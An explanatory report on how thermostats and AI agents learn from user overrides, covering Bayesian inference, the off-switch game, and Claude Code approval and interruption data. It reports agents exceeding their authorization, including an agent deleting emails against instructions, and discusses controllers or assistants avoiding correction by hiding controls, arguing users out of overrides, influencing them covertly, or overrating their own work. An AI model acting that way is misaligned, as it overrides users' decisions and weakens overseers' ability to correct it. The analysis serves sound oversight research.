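In the direct design, the model treated a button press as evidence rather than an order, so someone might have to press several times to move the setpoint by half a degree. One woman noticed that it took four presses and concluded that the thermostat was counting in tenths.

She nevertheless understood that the thermostat was learning how much warmth she wanted at each price. Some other users thought it was learning what times of day they changed the temperature. This mistake was more common with the indirect design, even among users with technical training, perhaps because that design hid the model's response for an hour.

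Everyone interviewed was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices, though one said only "as long as it's very straightforward for me to override". A few disliked the results. The woman who had counted the presses sometimes came home to a house that was far too warm, apparently because heating was cheap and the model accounted only for price.

Many people used the boost button as the researchers intended, for example on unusually cold mornings. One woman, however, pressed it when she saw a price of 5 pence. The model was supposed to learn this kind of preference, but it ignored the press because boosts counted as exceptions.

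In the usage logs, households with direct learning changed the setpoint from the main screen 13 times on average, compared with 37 times for the manual group, but they edited their heating schedules 48 times, compared with 18. A company that tracked only the setpoint changes might overestimate how much work direct learning saved. With so few homes, none of these differences is statistically significant.

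*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, describes a similar problem more generally. When the preferences a system infers don't match what residents feel, automatic control can produce results that are hard to correct.

### How a controller uses an override

A controller that learns needs a way to score its own actions. A common objective is

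total cost = β × discomfort + (1 − β) × energy cost

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on comfort. The designer chooses it, and the choice can matter a great deal. In a simulated building in *CityLearn v2*, a controller had to balance cooling against electricity use. Tripling the penalty for overcooling reduced both discomfort and electricity use by 3%. Raising the penalty to twelve times its original level saved 12% of the electricity but nearly doubled the discomfort.

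To train a controller in simulation, researchers who infer discomfort from overrides need an override model, which gives the chance that a simulated person will intervene. The model in *CityLearn v2* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bT))

where p is the probability of an override in the next hour and T is the indoor temperature. The constants a and b come from thermostat records. Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, estimated them for two groups of homes. On winter mornings and evenings, their figures give these chances that somebody will turn up the heating:

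| Indoor temperature | "Average" homes | "Tolerant" homes |
|---|---|---|
| 21°C | 2% | 0.6% |
| 19°C | 15% | 3% |
| 17°C | 57% | 14% |

The equation implies that feeling cold causes people to override, partly because of how the researchers chose the homes. Of 701, they kept the 119 in which overrides became noticeably more common as the temperature fell. That is a reasonable way to isolate discomfort, but the simulated households used to train a controller would not include any like the other 582. The "tolerant" label is also doubtful, because people in those homes turned up the heating at lower temperatures, and some may just have been saving money.

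One way for the controller to learn from an override is to update its estimate of the preferred temperature. Suppose the current estimate is 20°C and has three times the weight of one new input. If somebody asks for 23°C, the estimate moves a quarter of the way, to 20.75°C. After ten more inputs, the estimate has thirteen times the weight of a new one, and a request 3°C above it moves it by only about 0.2°C. If past inputs count for little, one visit from a guest with different preferences can change the schedule, but if they count for a lot, users will feel ignored. No fixed weight solves both problems, because the right weight depends on why the person made the change.

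Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions and gradually favours those that led to better results. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, Liang, Say and colleagues (2025) trained a controller this way on a simulated home in Melbourne. The simulated occupants want 22°C. When the temperature is 1.5°C off and the controller isn't correcting it, they have a 25% chance of overriding in any 15 minutes, and at 3°C they are certain to.

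An override takes effect immediately, and the controller keeps a record of it for four hours. Each new override adds to the discomfort penalty according to how many others there were in the previous four hours, with recent ones counting most. The formula as printed doesn't count the new override itself, so an isolated one adds nothing. The controller gets a small bonus when someone is home and doesn't override it.

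Liang and colleagues report that their method saved money while maintaining or improving comfort, but the temperatures don't support the comfort claim very well. On average, the learning controller left occupied rooms outside the comfort range 10% of the time, with an average error of 1.8°C. A simple controller that aimed for 22°C whenever someone was home did so 3% of the time, with an average error of 0.5°C. These averages include versions that gave comfort little weight.

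A controller can also respond to overrides without learning what people want. *CityLearn v2* summarises a simulation of ten homes that Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues (2024) describe in full in *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response*. In the simulation, an override changes the setpoint for four hours, and then the old schedule returns. The controller learns how to heat each house to the current setpoint, but if a household's preferences change, the household has to edit the schedule itself.

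That design can still go wrong. In one simulated home, the temperature fell below 16°C and the occupants repeatedly raised the setpoint, eventually to 22°C. By the time the house reached 22°C, the setpoint had gone back to just under 20°C, so the controller treated the extra warmth as an error and began to correct it.

*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) compared three types of learning controller. The method of control affected the results much more than the choice of data used to predict people's preferences. One type adjusted the temperature readily and favoured comfort, while another rarely intervened and used the least energy. Two thermostats that predict a household's preferences equally well may therefore control its temperature quite differently.

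### One override against ten silences

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much an override or a silence should change a controller's beliefs. Suppose the controller starts with a 50% belief that a user dislikes the evening setting. A user who dislikes it overrides on 25% of evenings, and one who doesn't dislike it overrides on 2%, perhaps because a guest is cold. After one override, the probability of dislike is

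(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 93%

A silent evening is much weaker evidence, because even people who dislike the setting leave it alone 75% of the time:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 43%

Ten independent silent evenings together lower the probability to about 6%. One override offsets about nine silent evenings, so if a user overrides once and then leaves the thermostat alone for ten evenings, the probability ends up at 46%, close to where it started.

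These probabilities depend on the two override rates. If users who are happy with the setting still change it on 15% of evenings, because they are cooking or have just come in from a run, one override raises the probability only to 63%. The calculation also assumes that the ten evenings without an override are independent. Someone who leaves the thermostat alone on Monday because they lost an argument about the temperature will probably leave it alone on Tuesday for the same reason. If one cause explains all ten evenings, they count as one, and the probability stays at 43%.

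If the user doesn't know that the control exists, the absence of overrides isn't evidence that they like the setting. They won't override it either way, so the probability that they like it stays at 50% no matter how many evenings pass.

A controller usually can't tell which users these are. If 24% of users don't know how to adjust the thermostat, as in the Delaware survey, and this has nothing to do with whether they like the setting, the probabilities change like this:

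| Silent evenings in a row | Probability of dislike if everyone knows the control | Probability of dislike if 24% don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 45% |
| 10 | 6% | 25% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 32% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 41% |

In the last column, the probability falls at first and then rises again. A contented user who knows the control should touch it about twice in a hundred evenings. If nobody has touched it in that time, the user most likely doesn't know how to use it, and the probability is almost back to its starting value. The system should therefore show the user the control after a long period without overrides. Once the user has overridden the setting, the system can rule out this explanation and give later periods without overrides more weight.

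### The fault in minimizing overrides

Overrides are fairly good evidence of discomfort, so designers might train a controller to minimize them. Kaspar and colleagues considered penalizing overrides in their ten-home simulation but decided against it, partly because a penalty might have made the heating swing up and down even more. The number of overrides still fell during training. That fall is useful evidence of better control because the controllers had no incentive to reduce the count in any other way.

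A system with an incentive to reduce overrides can do so without making anyone more comfortable. Suppose 40 of 100 households dislike a setting and a quarter of them override it, which makes ten overrides. A redesigned app then hides the control behind two menus, and only 5% of the dissatisfied households override. The count falls to two, although the same 40 households are unhappy. At that rate, the company could choose a harsher setting that 80 households dislike and still record only four overrides.

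Even if a thermostat's controller can only switch the heating on and off, its maker can redesign the app. If the maker tests several versions of the app and keeps the one with the fewest overrides, the override control can become harder to find even if nobody intends to obstruct users.

The controller can achieve much the same thing by shifting the discomfort onto people who rarely override. Suppose two people share a house and want different temperatures. One overrides on 40% of the evenings when they are uncomfortable, and the other on 4%. A controller that minimizes overrides will favour the first person even if the second is much more uncomfortable.

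Liang and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they tested their trained controller on less responsive occupants, lowering the maximum chance of an override from 100% to as little as 50%. The total cost fell slightly because fewer overrides meant a lower discomfort cost, even though the rooms' average distance from 22°C changed little in most versions.

Gradual changes also make it harder to learn from overrides. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that shifts a household's schedule over several weeks until it uses 5 to 10% less heating and cooling. Users can change the temperature or schedule at any time. But if a thermostat counts each small shift that the user doesn't override as a new preference, it will end up treating its own changes as evidence of what the user wants.

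Replacing overrides with voluntary complaints doesn't fix this. In the home trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during 30 days of learning control. The learning controller reduced energy use by 21% when adjusted for outdoor temperature, but by only 8% when adjusted for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. Part of the saving may have come from a cooler house, although the margins of error are wide. Three complaints in a month are too few to show whether the occupants minded. The researchers also calculated a standard comfort index, but they had to assume what people were wearing and doing.

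A better objective would penalize the estimated discomfort of everyone in the home, including people who never touch the thermostat. A lack of overrides would lower that estimate only as far as the calculation above justifies, and the system would sometimes ask occupants directly. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, tuned a controller with binary preference feedback. Over two simulated months, the tuned controller improved the occupants' utility by up to 23% compared with a baseline controller. Real occupants would get tired of frequent questions, so the system should ask only when the answer could change the setting.

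### The off-switch game

An objective that penalizes overrides gives a machine an incentive to avoid correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes conditions under which a machine has an incentive to allow it. In the paper's model, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

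Let U be the action's value to the human, with switching off worth zero. If the robot acts without asking, it expects E[U], the average of U over its beliefs. If it defers to a human who knows U and chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so the robot expects

E[max(U, 0)]

The robot's expected payoff from deferring is never less than E[U] or zero. It is greater than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain about U, it gains nothing by deferring.

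Suppose a warmer evening thermostat setting has a 70% chance of being worth $1 to the household and a 30% chance of costing it $2 in lost comfort. The setting is worth 10 cents on average if the household can't override it. A perfectly informed household that can override it gains 70 cents on average, because it rejects the setting exactly when it would lose.

Real households often don't override when they are dissatisfied, so the benefit is smaller. The next table uses the override rates from the Bayesian example and assumes that an override comes early enough to avoid the loss. In the last row, a one-tap notice raises a dissatisfied household's chance of overriding from 25% to 50%.

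| Household | Override rate (share of evenings) | Average value per evening |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the control, or can't use it | 0% | 10 cents |
| Knows about the control | 9% | 24 cents |
| Gets a one-tap notice | 16% | 39 cents |

Here the household does better as the override rate rises. A controller that minimizes overrides would choose the first row, while one that aims to satisfy the household's preferences but is uncertain what they are would choose the last. In this game, the second controller therefore has a reason to tell people about the override control and make it easy to use, as well as to leave it working.

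### Objections to the off-switch argument

The result depends on people making reasonably good decisions, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise. If the household in the thermostat example chooses wrongly on one evening in five, deferring is worth 44 cents, still far more than the 10 cents from acting. But if the machine estimates a 95% chance that the household will like the setting, acting is worth 85 cents and deferring only 74. The more confident the machine is, the fewer human mistakes it takes for acting to look better than deferring.

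This is a serious problem for a machine that learns, because learning reduces its uncertainty. After ten evenings without an override, the controller in the Bayesian example puts the chance that the user dislikes the setting at 6%. If it also assumes that people misjudge one evening in five, a single override raises that chance only to about 20%. The controller would calculate that the setting was still worth 40 cents and ignore the override. But if the user had only just discovered the control, the earlier evenings were no evidence of what they preferred, and the override was the only real evidence the controller had.

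Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a general version of this objection. A machine that learns people's values has a reason to obey a shutdown command only if the command provides information about which actions are valuable. If the designers specify the possible values incorrectly, the machine can lose that reason. A thermostat that mistakes users' ignorance for consent has an error of this kind.

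The machine may also have information that the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in that case a machine can do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal. A thermostat might have data showing that electricity is about to become very expensive. Often the obvious remedy is to tell the household, but people can't absorb all of a machine's information before every decision.

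Utility programmes also violate the assumption that the machine's only objective is to satisfy the user's preferences. When a utility needs to cut demand, a customer's override may show that the customer is hot without giving the utility a reason to stop. The system's uncertainty about the customer's preferences helps only if its objective gives weight to them.

Even where the argument works, correction matters in it only as information. People may also have a right to decide about their own homes when they are mistaken, and that right shouldn't disappear because a thermostat calculates a 95% chance that they are wrong. A designer can protect it by having the thermostat follow every override for the evening, however low the calculated chance that the person is right, and use its probabilities only to choose the next day's schedule. The indirect design in the British trial came close to this,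 but it kept the chosen temperature for only an hour.

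## General-purpose AI assistants and agents acting for users

A thermostat's user overrides it by changing one number. An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, edit files or send messages, and its user can refuse a step before it happens, stop the agent partway through a task or object to the result afterwards. Companies and researchers have counted all three, mostly for agents that write software, and these counts are the closest equivalent to override data for general-purpose AI.

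### Approvals and interruptions

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

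The nearest match for a thermostat override is a user interrupting the agent during a turn. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. According to Anthropic, this is because experienced users no longer approve every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

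That change of method probably can't account for the whole increase. Suppose sessions with and without automatic approval have the same number of turns, and users interrupt a fixed share of turns in each kind. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as automatic approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Another possible reason, which Anthropic mentions, is that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more correction.

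Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% had little to do with the quality of the work, because the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Korus-Du and colleagues describe an override of home heating as "one observable event but not one explanation", and this is also true of an interruption.

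An agent can also stop to ask the user for input. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

### What a 97% approval rate is worth

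Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may have read each prompt and agreed, or clicked without reading.

Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

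These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an approval proves. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. After an approval, the chance that the command is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) = 0.9%

The approval lowers the estimated risk from 1% to 0.9%, and a refusal would have raised it to about 4%. The two approval rates come from different groups. Real users may be more careful than the testers, who had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, but they would have to be much more careful for their approval to lower the estimate substantially.

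Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows, whereas a permission prompt often requires the user to judge whether a line of code is safe to run. Rejecting a plan may also just be a way to request a better one.

Anthropic responded by asking users for permission less often. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with the permission checks switched off. From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans started by default in "auto mode", in which a separate automated check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. This check caught 89% of the planted commands. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and a full comparison would also count the harmless commands the check blocks, but permission requests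 that people have stopped reading are easy to improve on.

The new default makes the usage figures harder to interpret. Before August, someone who ran Claude Code without prompts had chosen to, but a user in auto mode today may just have kept the default, like the Sacramento customers who stayed on a price plan because the utility had put them on it.

### Objections after the work is done

Independent data partly contradict Anthropic's. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but the agent asked for clarification in only about 3%, whereas Anthropic found that the agent stopped more often than users interrupted it. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic also counts requests for passwords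 and test results as stops. The programmers in SWE-chat are also early adopters who are comfortable sharing their work publicly, so they may not be typical users.

These users usually let the agent finish before objecting, and only about one in eleven of their objections was an interruption. A language model classified about 46% of their prompts as containing a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. Counting only interruptions would make these users seem much more satisfied than they were, just as relying on the Delaware thermostat records alone would have missed the complaints that ended the earlier pilot.

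People may also object less over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in these projects fell.

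Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had grown careless, reasoning that people who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But it is sensible to check a reliable colleague's work less closely, and an approval usually needs fewer comments than a refusal. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the code was getting better, so the records can't show whether the agents had earned the reviewers' trust or the reviewers were paying too little attention. Planting known faults in some of the submissions, as Anthropic did with commands, would give better evidence.

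Published studies of assistants that control home devices tend to report opinions rather than overrides. Participants in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) found an ordinary smart-home app burdensome for complex tasks and liked having several devices adjusted to their preferences at once. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compares a medication assistant that waits for confirmation, one that acts but offers an undo button, and one that acts without either. The researchers collected ratings and interviewed 11 older adults. A longer trial of these designs could record how often people press undo and whether they still do so after a month.

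### The developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should treat a user who wants something that seems unwise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic trains its models towards, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Claude should consider the goal behind a request and the standards a user wouldn't think to mention, and ask when the meaning is really unclear.

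Under these rules, users have the right to make decisions about their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it may say so but should then do it the user's way. It should give weight to the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards letting the user decide.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company has changed substantially since the first version in 2024, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The 2025 editions have a firmer structure, called the chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules outrank instructions from developers who build products on the model, and developers' instructions outrank users' instructions. If two instructions from the same source conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. The model should consider the intention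 behind an instruction as well as its wording. If a request seems to work against the user's broader goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision.

The Model Spec also limits this deference. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section on balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm and abuse. An October 2025 revision discouraged responses that might isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

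Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave, and Anthropic says on its website that Claude might not always live up to its constitution. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on tasks in which the user had authorised some actions and not others. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% in runs where they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in the others. Agents may consult more on some kinds of task than on others, so the gap doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. The researchers built the tasks from real cases that had caused trouble, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

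### A request for 68°F at peak price

Suppose a user tells a home assistant in June to "keep my bills low". On a hot July afternoon, as the most expensive hours begin, the user tells it to cool the house to 68°F. This will cost an extra $4.50 if it takes two extra kilowatts for three hours at 75 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price SMUD charged on critical days in its trial.

Under both companies' rules, the assistant should start cooling first. Under the Model Spec, the later July order replaces the June instruction where they conflict. Under Anthropic's constitution, the temperature of a person's home is clearly that person's own business. The assistant should also mention the $4.50, since the user asked for low bills and may have forgotten the price. It can do this while the air conditioner is running, so the user doesn't have to reply before getting relief.

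Some other responses might look helpful but would put the assistant's own reading of the June instruction ahead of a plain order without telling the user. For example, the assistant could stop at 71°F because the user probably won't notice, or let the house get unusually warm the next day to make up the $4.50.

The rules give less guidance about how long the change should last. The user may want 68°F for this evening, for the rest of the heatwave or from now on. Thermostat makers settle this by holding the new setting for a fixed time, but an assistant can ask "Just for tonight?" and get a one-word answer. If the user doesn't answer, the assistant should return to the old setting the next day, because the user never withdrew the request for low bills. If the user asks for 68°F three afternoons in a row, the assistant has good reason to ask whether saving money still matters as much.

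Concern for the user's wellbeing could change how the assistant words the warning. If a user has mentioned being behind on the rent, the assistant might state the cost more prominently and suggest cooling only the bedroom, but it would still have no good reason to refuse the request.

The answer may be different if a utility supplies the assistant. In OpenAI's chain of command, the utility would be the developer, whose instructions take priority over the user's, so it could forbid settings below 78°F in an emergency. Askell and colleagues also let a company restrict what Claude does for users, but the company may not make Claude work against them, and Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. An assistant could therefore enforce a lock like Xcel's, but it couldn't pretend that the air conditioner was broken. Whether the utility was entitled to impose the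 lock would still depend on questions such as whether customers had consented in advance.

### Where thermostats are a poor guide

A thermostat override shows whether the user wanted the temperature higher or lower, and by how much. When someone stops an agent that has edited forty files, the interruption itself shows only that something was wrong, which could be one file or the whole approach. The user also can't set a single slider in advance, as ecobee's customers can, to cover everything the agent might have to trade off.

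Users can make up for some of this by explaining their reasons. The man whose Nest kept repeating the change he had made for his visiting daughter could have told an assistant that it was only for her stay. An agent's record of overrides can be much more informative than a thermostat's when users explain them, but less informative when they don't.

An agent's mistakes are also harder to undo than a thermostat's. A wrong temperature usually causes an uncomfortable evening or wastes a few dollars. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions developers' agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. If each of 200 actions had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one would be about 80%. In practice, these actions are probably concentrated in certain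 jobs, so that many tasks have none and a few have dozens.

An override can prevent an irreversible action only if it takes effect before the action does. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. The instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The off-switch game assumes that the human's veto takes effect before the action, but the agent had already begun deleting before Yue could stop it.

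An agent could take reversible actions without asking and check with the user before irreversible ones. But developers shouldn't count on the model alone to make that distinction. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, agents exceeded their authority about as often when direct harm followed (17.9%) as when it didn't (20.8%).

Users can't feel a security hole in a program the way they can feel that a thermostat has made a room too hot. Baumann and colleagues found that 55.9% of the agent's code reached the finished version when humans and agents wrote code together, compared with 65.0% when the agent wrote nearly everything. But new vulnerabilities per thousand lines rose from 0.15 to 0.47 when the agent wrote nearly everything. If leaving the agent's work unchanged is taken as a sign of satisfaction, as it usually is, users were happier with the less secure code. Baumann and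 colleagues note that the higher percentage could mean better-targeted work or less scrutiny, and the vulnerabilities make less scrutiny more likely. Programmers have tools to test an agent's code, but Anthropic observes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

The other large difference is the effort of checking the work. Pressing "stop" takes a second, as it does on a thermostat, but deciding whether to press it can take twenty minutes of reading. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, that reading costs $20. If one change in a hundred contains a serious fault, and reading always finds it, checking is worth the time only when the fault would cost more than $2,000. Many people who approve without reading are therefore acting sensibly, but their approval isn't evidence that the work is good.

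Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use. They claim that developers leave nearly all oversight to users without giving them the means to do it, and that long reliance on automation weakens the skills oversight requires. This is a position paper rather than an experiment, but the testers who refused fewer dangerous commands after fifty prompts fit the first of these claims. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents that give overseers what they need to think critically. For the home assistant, this could be as simple as showing "$4.50 more until 7 p.m." beside the temperature, so that the user doesn't have to look up the cost.

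### Talking users out of an override

Xcel kept customers from changing the temperature by locking their thermostats, and a language model might get the same result by arguing with them. Suppose a user asks for 68°F, the model brings up the strained grid, the neighbours who are doing their part and the $4.50, and the user gives in. There would be no override in the log, and the user couldn't complain of being locked out.

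The assistant could also try to influence the user covertly, for instance by bringing up the strained grid whenever the user mentions the weather. A rule against hidden influence would forbid this but would still allow the assistant to argue openly.

Assistants should still be allowed to argue openly, because people learn from it. A reminder gives a user who forgot about the peak price a good reason to change their mind. Askell and colleagues accept influence through evidence and sound reasoning, and rule out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. One sentence about the $4.50 clearly passes that test. Five accurate paragraphs might pass too, but a tired parent could give in just to end the conversation. A stricter limit seems right for reversible choices in someone's own home. The assistant should carry out the order, give the relevant fact once, and raise it again only if something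 changes.

Developers could test whether such a comment informs people or pressures them into giving up the cooling. When users ask for expensive cooling, developers could show the cost to a random half of them, then ask everyone the next morning whether they regretted their choice. Suppose 90 in 100 go ahead without the comment and 60 in 100 go ahead with it. If regret is less common among those who saw the comment, it probably gave them information they wanted. If regret is more common, the comment led some of them to give up a cool evening that was worth $4.50 to them.

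### An assistant that overrates its own work

A thermostat's builders choose what it optimizes. If they choose the electricity bill, the device needs only the price of electricity and the amount used to calculate it. A general-purpose assistant often has to judge for itself which of two letters, plans or analyses is better. Researchers who use language models as judges have found that the models tend to favour their own output.

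This bias does the most damage when a user overrides the assistant, because the assistant then has to judge whether the user knows something it doesn't or has made a mistake. Suppose users are right in 70 of 100 disagreements, and the assistant recognises this in only 40 of those 70. If it argues whenever it thinks the user is wrong, it will argue against the better choice 30 times, and it may well persuade the user.

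Developers can measure the bias by having people grade both versions without knowing which is whose. The bias may be small in household matters. Until someone measures it, an assistant's confidence that the user is mistaken is a poor reason to delay an override that the user can reverse the next day.
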